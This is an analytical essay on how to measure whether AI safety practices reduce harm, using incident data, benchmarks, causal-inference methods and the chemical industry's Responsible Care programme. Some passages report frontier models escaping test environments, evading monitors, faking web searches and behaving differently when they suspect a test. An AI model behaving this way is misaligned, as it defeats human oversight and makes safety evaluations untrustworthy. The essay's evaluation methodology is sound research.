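*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) seems to offer strong evidence for internal monitoring. The study selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and looked for evidence that the companies had met various duties, including the European Union's requirement to monitor high-risk AI systems after release. It found full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty in about 21 of the 24 incidents (87.5%) that companies had detected through their own monitoring, compared with about 24 of the 456 (5.3%) that journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had found.

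Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge two kinds of selection. Companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, which could explain their compliance. The database also probably misses many incidents that companies detect and fix before anyone outside hears of them, so the 24 may come from unusually well-governed companies.

The coding creates a more basic problem. The researchers judged whether a company had complied with the monitoring duty by how the incident was detected and whether reports of it contained words associated with monitoring. They then compared compliance between internally and externally detected incidents. Because internal detection counted towards compliance, some of the gap would exist whatever the companies had done. It evidently didn't guarantee a pass, since three of the 24 internally detected cases failed.

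The search for monitoring words probably adds to the gap. When a company finds a problem itself, the public account is likely to draw on the company's description of how it did so, whereas a journalist who finds a problem may never mention the company's monitoring, even if the company does a lot of it.

Suppose the rule passes every internally detected case, and passes other cases only if their reports mention monitoring, which 5% do. Internally detected cases would then score 100% and the rest 5%, even if every company monitored its systems equally well. The study's significance test (p < 0.001) can't rule this out, because it shows only that detection method and compliance are related.

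The figures were 95.8% and 58.1% on a broader American standard, which also gives credit for actions such as withdrawing a faulty system. The much smaller gap suggests the coding matters, although that standard also includes monitoring. Some of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted its law in 2024, so the companies could not have been complying with it.

The study covers only incidents and has no data on harms that monitoring averted, so even perfect coding wouldn't show that monitoring prevents harm. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that wider monitoring could raise compliance from below 10% to above 85%, but they warn that this is not a causal estimate. The projection deserves little weight because of how they measured compliance.

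### Incidents that only companies know about

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from September 2026, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping restricted test environments, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitors. Many of the incidents had not become public, which suggests that public counts leave out a large number.

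Some of these incidents happened during internal tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some were failed attempts, and most were not known to have caused harm in the real world. Comparing their number with the 1,460 in the AI Incident Database therefore doesn't show that the public sees a few percent of the harm. But the public databases would miss nearly all of the incidents described here, including any serious ones.

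The number of incidents a company records also depends on how much it tests. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a hypothetical company that made 10,000 such runs would record 150 attempts, and one that made 500,000 would record 7,500. Mills notes that leading companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour adds up to a large count. Dividing by the number of runs would help only if the companies used equally difficult tasks.

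### Standard tests as the outcome

An analyst could compare developers by how their models perform on the same test instead of by incident reports. Gray Swan's test of cheating, for example, gives every model the same scenarios. The analyst knows how many attempts each model made and can check them all for failures, so press coverage and missing usage figures don't affect the comparison.

Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a well-known test, which may improve the score more than it improves behaviour elsewhere. Developers that adopt outside testing may have more practice at such training. Published results can also be hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

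A safety score may also partly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a large analysis of safety benchmarks, warned that developers can raise some safety scores just by making models more capable, without reducing overall risk. Developers with highly capable models have more reason to commission outside testing, so readers could mistake the effect of ability on their scores for an effect of testing.

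Some tests combine several traits in one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and found that several traits predicted models' responses far better than one. A model can therefore be good at refusing one kind of request and bad at refusing another, so its average depends on the mix of questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting each kind of failure by how often the situation arises in real use, which could reverse the ranking of two models.

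| | Fails on common requests | Fails on rare requests | Test average (half of each) | In use (99% common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2% | 20% | 11% | 2.2% |
| Developer B | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6.0% |

Developer B does better on the test but fails nearly three times as often in use. B could still be safer than A if the rare requests are for help with a biological weapon, so an analyst would also need to weight failures by how much damage they do.

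Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, looked at dangerous tasks in which the model's reasoning was visible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a model that always suspected a test would score 15 percentage points better than an otherwise identical model that never did. But the dangers may also have been most obvious in the episodes that looked most like tests, which could explain the difference instead. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

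*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one developer's frontier model was misaligned because the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was being tested.

### How test results relate to behaviour in use

OpenAI has produced some of the best evidence on this question because it can observe its models both in tests and in use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the results.

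The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a misbehaviour's real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's established test, which uses prompts that had previously provoked bad behaviour, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual or violent material. For those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the established test 54%, which is close to chance. One reason for the gap may be that tests are easy to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, a model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

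The simulation's predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less useful for comparing developers than its size suggests, because much of it may reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation also greatly underestimated one behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

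Comparing developers requires conversations that everyone can use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often three recent OpenAI models would misbehave. The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Errors that large would make it hard to detect the effect of a practice that halved misbehaviour, unless the errors were similar for every developer. The predictions were far worse for the kinds of failure most connected with AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software.

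Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on WildChat. For the 11 models that Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had scored, the two rankings were almost identical. They caution that both methods may be measuring general quality. An OpenAI model did the judging. They had data on real use only for OpenAI's models, so they could not check whether the ranking of companies holds in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

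These studies measure misbehaviour in conversations, which is only an indirect measure of harm to people. In the child-related incidents collected in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, harm occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance or a poor choice of setting than alongside defects in the model. At a school near Baltimore, for example, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. A test of the detector might have caught the error, but not the lack of a human check before the police responded.

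Test scores are better for judging some safety practices than others. They can show whether fixing the flaws that outside testers found improved a model, but they are a poor measure of a practice such as closing abusers' accounts, which can prevent harm without changing the model.

### Disasters too rare to count

The harms that worry people most may not have happened yet, and a clean record says less than it seems to. Call one developer operating for one year a developer-year. If disasters strike each developer independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in 20 developer-years is e^(−20λ). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is

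e^(−20λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / 20 = 0.15

If ten developers each faced an annual risk of disaster of about 15%, we would expect three disasters in two years, but there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of none. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% with 95% confidence would take 300 developer-years without a disaster, or 30 years for ten developers. Their models would change many times in that period, so the early years would be weak evidence of the risk in later ones.

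Comparing adopters with non-adopters is harder still. Suppose a practice halves the annual risk of disaster from 10% to 5%, and we observe each group for ten developer-years. We would expect one disaster among the non-adopters and half a disaster among the adopters, with a 22% chance that neither group has any. If the non-adopters have one and the adopters none, the difference could easily be luck.

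Tests can provide more trials than history does, but they can also miss rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that existing public benchmarks could be large enough for common harms but are about a thousand times too small for rare ones. By the same arithmetic, a model that passes all 520 prompts in a test could still fail on about 0.6% of such prompts. Simulating real conversations helps, but Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not show a failure that happens once in 10 million.

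### Near misses and reporting duties

Near misses, such as a dangerous action that a monitor blocks in time, are more common than disasters and so provide more data. If developers that adopted a practice had 20 near misses and those that didn't had 40, with the same amount of use, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses through a confidential system. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* contrasts that system with the less standardised logs kept for AI in healthcare and content moderation. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent of aviation's system for AI.

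Near misses are even harder to detect than harm, because nobody is hurt and only the company may know that anything happened. A developer with good monitoring and staff who feel free to report mistakes will record more of them. A practice can also prevent disasters while increasing the number of near misses, as when a new monitor blocks dangerous actions that would previously have gone through.

Reporting duties could make incident figures more comparable by setting one definition and one deadline for every company. At present, the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses, while California's covers a few events that come before any harm. But companies can report only the incidents they know about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

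Duties would help more if companies also had to report usage figures and enough detail to match individual incidents across sources. Analysts could then estimate how many incidents each company misses, using a method from epidemiology called capture–recapture. In the earlier example, the adopter found 30 incidents. If its users separately reported 20, and the company had already found 10 of those, then it probably finds about half of all incidents, and the true total is about 60. If the non-adopter found 20 incidents and its users reported 25, with five on both lists, it finds about a fifth, and the total is about 100. The adopter would then have had fewer incidents than the non-adopter, even though it found more.

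The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If obvious incidents tend to appear on both, it will underestimate the total, perhaps by different amounts at different companies. It also needs individual reports from named companies. California, New York and Illinois plan to publish only anonymised totals, so under those laws only officials could use the method.

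## How much hidden bias remains

Better incident figures would correct measurement errors, but not the bias from confounders that nobody has measured, such as safety culture. An analyst who has matched developers on every available characteristic still doesn't know how much of that bias remains. Researchers in other fields have sometimes found out by running a randomised experiment and checking whether observational methods give the same answer.

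### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde made the best-known check of this kind in 1986. He used the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts and former offenders. A random draw decided who took part, so the experiment gave an unbiased estimate of the effect on men's 1978 earnings, a rise of $886. LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and the Current Population Survey, and estimated the effect again with the methods economists used at the time. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reprints the results.

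| Method | Compared with men in the Panel Study | Compared with men in the Population Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, education and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference-in-differences | +$425 | +$1,714 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for age | −$749 | +$195 |
| Adjusted for everything measured, including 1975 earnings | −$1,228 | −$805 |

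Most of these figures make a helpful programme look harmful. The men in the two surveys were a poor comparison group because they had earned about $19,000 and $14,000 on average in 1975, while the trainees had earned about $3,000. Difference-in-differences came closest to the experimental result, but adding age to the calculation changed the estimate by more than $1,000. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing between the models, so an analyst without the experiment would not have known which figure to believe.

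Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied in 1999 with a more hopeful result. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which gave them two years of earnings before the training. They used propensity scores to discard men in the surveys who resembled no trainee. Their estimates came close to the experimental figure of $1,794 for this smaller group.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, most of them newer. After they dropped people without a good match, all ten gave similar estimates when the comparison men came from the Population Survey, and these centred on the experimental result. With men from the Panel Study, the estimates were also similar to each other, but all were negative, while the experimental figure for the corresponding trainees was +$306. The estimates were imprecise enough for chance to explain that gap. In LaLonde's original sample, which lacks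 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates were negative too. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they all leave out the same unmeasured confounders.

Even the success with the Population Survey seems to have been partly luck, because large errors for different trainees roughly cancelled out in the average. In the full sample, the observational estimates for trainees with different backgrounds ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

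Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates a programme's effect on something it could not have changed, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training began. The estimate from the experimental data was correctly near zero, but every observational method showed a large fall in earnings. The trainees therefore differed from similar-looking men in ways that the other measurements didn't capture. The main analysis may have removed some of this bias by adjusting for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test could not do. A study of Massachusetts lottery players, which had data on six years of earlier earnings, passed the same kind of test.

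An analyst could run a placebo test on AI developers by estimating the "effect" of an audit on incidents that occurred well before the company began preparing for it. An apparent benefit would suggest selection bias. But with nine developers, the test would have little chance of detecting even a large bias, so a pass would not be very reassuring.

### A workplace wellness programme

Most of the men in LaLonde's surveys had never had a chance to join the training. A closer parallel to voluntary safety practices is a programme that some people join and others turn down. Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, studied one at the University of Illinois. They recruited 4,834 employees and randomly selected 3,300 to be offered health screening, a questionnaire about their habits, and activities such as classes on managing disease. The other 1,534 could not take part.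 Of those offered the programme, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire.

In the 13 months before the study, these participants' medical spending was already $115 a month lower than that of employees who turned the offer down, a gap equal to 24% of average spending. They also used the campus gym more and were more likely to have run in a local race.

Jones and colleagues estimated the programme's effect in two ways. They made the usual observational comparison of participants with non-participants, adjusting for a wide range of earlier characteristics. They also used the random offer as an instrument, which gave an estimate free of selection bias.

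| First-year outcome | Observational estimate | Experimental estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$104 | +$52 |
| Ran in the local race | +2.4 percentage points | −1.1 percentage points |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Thinks management gives priority to health and safety | −0.7 percentage points | +7.7 percentage points |

The first three experimental estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The unadjusted observational estimate was a saving of $137 a month. If the programme had no effect on spending, adjusting for all those characteristics removed only about a quarter of the bias.

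The last row shows the opposite error, in which the observational comparison missed a real effect, possibly because employees who declined the offer still thought better of management for having made it. Both groups' opinions would then have risen, and comparing them would show no effect.

The direction of selection also depended on the outcome. Participants had lower medical spending than non-participants but were less likely to work more than 50 hours a week. Developers that adopt an AI safety practice could similarly be unusually careful about computer security but no better than their rivals at protecting children.

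The confidence intervals from the Illinois experiment exclude 84% of 112 earlier estimates of how workplace wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence from work. Selection bias in observational studies could explain only some of this disagreement, because the intervals also exclude 21 of the 22 estimates from earlier randomised trials. Jones and colleagues found signs that journals were less likely to publish studies without significant savings.

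### Advertising on Facebook

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether adjustment fails only because researchers have too little data. They used 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook, with a median of about 7.3 million users each and more than 5,000 measured characteristics per user. For each campaign, they ignored the control group and compared users who had seen the advertisement with eligible users who had not. They adjusted this comparison using propensity score matching and double machine learning, a relative of doubly robust estimation that uses flexible prediction models.

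| Median increase due to the advertisement | Early steps, such as viewing a page | Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | Final steps, such as buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Propensity-score matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |

Even the better method made advertisements look almost five times as effective at producing final steps as they were. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and the outcome depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. Facebook doesn't keep all the information from these auctions, so the 5,000 characteristics left out part of what determined who saw each advertisement. The errors were smaller in larger experiments and when fewer of the eligible users had seen the advertisement, both of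 which provide more people for comparison.

In all three cases, the most important factor was whether the data covered the reasons for taking part. Long records of the outcome and a comparison group that was similar from the start also helped. Studies of AI developers currently have neither, and outsiders rarely see a company's reasons for adopting a practice.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

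Without an experiment, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much hidden bias it would take to overturn a result, but can't measure how much bias remains. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, traces the method to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and others, who worked out how closely an unknown trait would have to be linked to both smoking and lung cancer to explain why the two go together.

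The E-value is the modern version of Cornfield's calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of adopters and 30% of non-adopters have a serious incident in a given year, after adjustment for everything measured. The risk ratio, RR, is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.37

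A hidden confounder could explain the whole difference if it were associated with adoption and with incidents by a factor of 2.37 each, but not if both associations were weaker.

Suppose that every non-adopter has a weak safety culture but only 42% of adopters do, so a weak culture is 2.37 times as common among non-adopters. Suppose also that a weak culture raises the chance of a serious incident from 12.7% to 30%, again a factor of 2.37. Non-adopters then have an incident rate of 30%, and adopters have a rate of 0.42 × 30% + 0.58 × 12.7%, or about 20%. These match the observed rates, even though the practice has no effect in this example.

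Safety culture could plausibly be that strong a confounder. Careless companies may well have more than twice as many serious incidents as careful ones, though nobody has measured this for AI developers. If culture were more closely tied to adoption, it would need less influence on harm. If a weak culture were nine times as common among non-adopters as among adopters, it would only have to raise the risk of an incident by a factor of 1.6. A cautious reader would therefore not treat this result as evidence that the practice works.

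The E-value for the American study of workplace safety certificates is about 1.8. A change that coincided with certification, such as a new manager, could explain the whole estimate if it were associated with both certification and injuries by that factor.

An E-value also does not account for chance unless the analyst calculates it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. If 40% of developers adopt, the difference between 20% and 30% would be statistically significant only with roughly 290 or more developers. With fewer, chance alone could explain the result.

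Paul Rosenbaum designed a different test for matched pairs. It uses a number, Γ (gamma), that limits how far the odds of adoption can differ between two developers that look alike. If Γ is 1, each developer in a pair has a 1/2 chance of being the adopter. If Γ is 2, one developer's odds of adopting may be up to twice the other's, so its chance of being the adopter in the pair may be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ) = 2/3.

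Suppose an analyst pairs ten adopters with ten similar non-adopters, and the adopter has fewer incidents in nine of the pairs. The table shows the probability of nine or more such pairs if the practice had no effect and hidden bias favoured it as much as Γ allows.

| Γ | Highest chance that the safer company is the adopter | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.046 |
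| 2 | 67% | 0.104 |

The result stops being significant when Γ is just above 1.5. The largest association in the survey of product managers was an odds ratio of 14.4, so a hidden difference of 1.5 would not be surprising. But the p-values assume the worst case, in which the hidden trait almost entirely determines which company in each pair is safer.

A result can be sensitive to hidden bias and still be correct. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies Rosenbaum's method to matched data from LaLonde's job-training study. The p-value is 0.002 assuming no hidden bias, and it rises above 0.05 when Γ reaches about 1.23. Yet the experiment confirmed that the training raised earnings.

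The robustness value, which Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, introduced, does a similar job for regression. It is the share of the remaining variation in both adoption and harm that a hidden confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. "Remaining" means what is left after the measured characteristics have explained as much as they can. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, show how to calculate it from figures in an ordinary regression table:

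f = |t| / √df

Robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of observations minus coefficients. Suppose a regression on 20 developers has four coefficients and gives a t of −2.5 for the practice. Then f is 2.5 / √16 = 0.625, and the robustness value is 46%. Safety culture would have to explain nearly half of the remaining variation in both adoption and harm to account for the whole estimate. By a related formula, it would have to explain only about 7% of each to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

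A larger study can be less robust to hidden bias. With 1,600 degrees of freedom and the same t, the robustness value is only 6%. A large sample can make a small effect statistically significant, but a weak confounder is enough to explain such an effect.

Analysts often compare these percentages with those for a characteristic they have measured. If revenue explained 10% of the remaining variation in both adoption and harm, safety culture would have to matter several times as much as revenue to eliminate the 46% result. But *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no general reason to assume measured characteristics show how much bias comes from unmeasured ones. Revenue would be a particularly poor guide to safety culture, which probably influences both adoption and harm more directly.

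Studies that use several models from each company need a corrected robustness value if the practice applies to a whole company. In that case, a confounder must also vary between companies, so it can't explain differences among one company's models. Strezhnev shows that the usual robustness value is too low because it doesn't account for this. In a reanalysis of a survey on rising sea levels and climate policy, where exposure varied by county, the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

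### Reporting a range

Manski's method starts with no assumption about how developers choose and reports every effect that the data allow.

Take the same invented rates, 0.2 for adopters and 0.3 for non-adopters, and suppose that 40% of developers adopt the practice. If every developer adopted it, the overall rate would be

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (non-adopters' rate with the practice)

Nobody has observed the rate in brackets, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the overall rate would be between 0.08 and 0.68. If no developer adopted the practice, the overall rate would be

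0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (adopters' rate without the practice)

which is between 0.18 and 0.58. The average effect is the first total minus the second, so it lies between 0.08 − 0.58 = −0.5 and 0.68 − 0.18 = +0.5. The practice might prevent a serious incident at half of all developers or cause one at half of them.

Without data, the range would run from −1 to +1, so the data halve it. However, for an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the range this method gives is always 1 wide and always includes zero. Adding more developers would not narrow it, and with few developers the range should be even wider to allow for chance.

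An assumption about who adopts narrows the range considerably. If careful firms adopt, adopters' rate would be no higher than non-adopters' if both groups used the practice or if neither did. Adopters' rate without the practice is then at most 0.3, and non-adopters' rate with it is at least 0.2. The average rate would be at least 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20 if everyone adopted, and at most 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30 if nobody did, so the practice can lower it by no more than 0.1. If risky firms adopt, the inequalities reverse, and the practice lowers the average rate by at least 0.1.

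| Assumption | Average effect on all developers | Effect on adopters |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 to +0.5 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| The practice never causes an incident | −0.5 to 0 | −0.8 to 0 |
| Careful firms adopt | −0.1 to +0.5 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Careful firms adopt, and the practice never causes an incident | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |
| Risky firms adopt | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to −0.1 |

The same data can show that the practice works or leave open whether it has any effect, depending on which firms the analyst thinks adopt it. Evidence about why firms adopt a practice may therefore be more useful than another year of incident reports. The direction of selection may also differ between kinds of harm, as the Illinois study showed.

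### Whether to wait for proof

If the estimated range for a practice's effect includes zero, a legislator still has to decide whether to require the practice. Some writers on AI policy want strong evidence before governments impose demanding rules, while others think waiting for that evidence is a mistake.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he also said that regulation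 must rest on empirical evidence.

These writers asked for proof that a risk exists, but similar reasoning applies to safety practices. A compulsory audit costs money and occupies scarce experts who might prevent more harm elsewhere. It could also reassure the public without making anyone safer. The wellness programmes are a warning, because American law encouraged them and they grew into an $8 billion industry, largely on the basis of studies that compared volunteers with everyone else.

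Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a disaster may have no precedent. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Companies also have a reason not to look for problems or record them, since a written warning can help someone who sues them. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) agrees that waiting for "clear proof of harm" makes no sense and compares the demand for it with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation.

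Casper and colleagues also note that the evidence-first article didn't list the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The omissions are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they work. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, but did not specify what regulators should do. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which consists largely of process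 rules.

Casper and colleagues include independent risk assessments among their 15 process rules and argue that process rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones. That is convincing for a registration form, but an outside audit that takes skilled people several weeks is a substantial burden. Such an audit may be worth doing for the information alone, but a legislator who expects it to reduce harm is relying on an effect that nobody has yet measured.

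Requiring statistical significance would be too strict a test in this industry. In the earlier example, a study of nine developers could miss a worthwhile reduction in harm about two times in three, so a legislator who waited for a significant result would reject many useful practices. It is better to compare a practice's cost with its possible benefit. Suppose an audit costs a company $20 million a year and a serious incident does $1 billion of damage (both invented figures). The audit pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of an incident by at least 0.02. If the credible range for its effect runs from −0.1 to 0, we can't tell from the data whether it does. If an incident would instead do $100 billion of damage, a reduction of 0.0002 would be enough, and the case for acting on weak evidence would be much stronger.

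Requiring a practice as a precaution can make it harder to learn whether the practice works. If an audit rule covers every developer from the same day, there are no non-adopters left to provide the best evidence of what would have happened without the audits. A reporting rule introduced the same way improves the data on every developer. Introducing the audit requirement at different times for similar companies would preserve a comparison for a while, but it would leave some companies without the protection the rule was meant to provide.

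## What studies of a chemical industry safety programme found

American chemical makers adopted a voluntary safety code decades before AI developers did, and economists have studied it with most of the methods described above. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and made the public angry at the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% to 14%. At the end of the 1980s, the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

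*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. Its six codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association expelled no firm for falling short in the programme's first decade, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

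Joining the programme did not guarantee that a company would keep its promises. In 1992, a campaign group phoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the plants responded and that only 17% of those answered every question.

### Emissions before and after the programme

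King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which manufacturing plants above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The register began in 1987, so it covers members and non-members before and after the programme started. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then gave each of 3,606 plants a yearly score for how far its emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

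In 1990, members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also worked in more polluting parts of the industry and polluted more than other firms in those parts. This fits the theory that risky firms volunteer, although King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of similar non-members. When King and Lenox added fixed effects, which remove each firm's lasting characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But it had not shrunk. The estimate grew to 0.070, while its standard error rose from 0.014 to 0.040. Fixed effects can learn about the programme only from firms that joined or left during those years, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. (For individual plants, the estimate did shrink, from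 0.021 to 0.009.)

King and Lenox also compared how fast total emissions fell before and after the programme began, and here the difference between members and non-members stayed significant with fixed effects. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 12 percentage points, and members' by about 1. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public pressure towards non-members. If so, the programme caused part of the non-members' improvement, which the comparison counts against it. The data also cover only three years before the programme, too few to show whether the two groups had been on parallel trends.

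### Instruments for membership

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that King and Lenox's fixed-effects analysis relied on too few firms and on poor production data. Plants had to report each year's output as a ratio of the previous year's, and a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 8 or 80 instead of 0.8.

Their own study covers 1988 to 2001 and uses several instruments for programme membership. One set describes a firm's other plants. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining the programme would require less extra work, so Dow would be more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant would then belong to a member firm for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Other instruments include whether the firm belonged to the trade association before the programme existed and whether it was a programme member the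 year before.

Without instrumental variables, membership was associated with about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. With them, the main estimates fell to between 3% and 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to +12%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have arisen because owners of dirtier plants were more likely to join.

That was an early version. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equal to about four years of the industry's usual progress. Pollution intensity rose by 15.1%, which is outside the earlier interval. The programme and the years studied were the same, but changing the sample and the model turned no clear effect into a large harmful one, and confidence intervals don't account for the uncertainty that such choices add.

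The instruments also have weaknesses. The same managers chose last year's membership, probably for the same reasons as this year's, so it may carry the selection bias it is meant to remove. Membership of the association before 1989 was decided earlier but may still reflect lasting traits, such as how much a firm worries about regulation. The New Jersey argument holds only if cleaning up one plant doesn't affect the firm's other plants. But Dow might adopt a company-wide pollution policy in response, which would make the programme look helpful, or move dirty production to Louisiana, which would make it look harmful.

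Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran a standard test of whether the instruments give compatible estimates, and the instruments passed. Instruments that share a flaw can also pass, because their estimates will all be wrong in the same direction.

### Fewer accidents, by very different amounts

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. It counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which employers must report to the federal workplace safety agency. The economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give further detail. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members.

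| Method | Members' rate without the programme | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 1.12 | +0.47 |
| Propensity-score matching | about 2.25 | −0.66 |
| Instrument | 4.31 | −2.99 |

(The last row starts from the statistical model's prediction of 1.32 for members, not the observed 1.59.)

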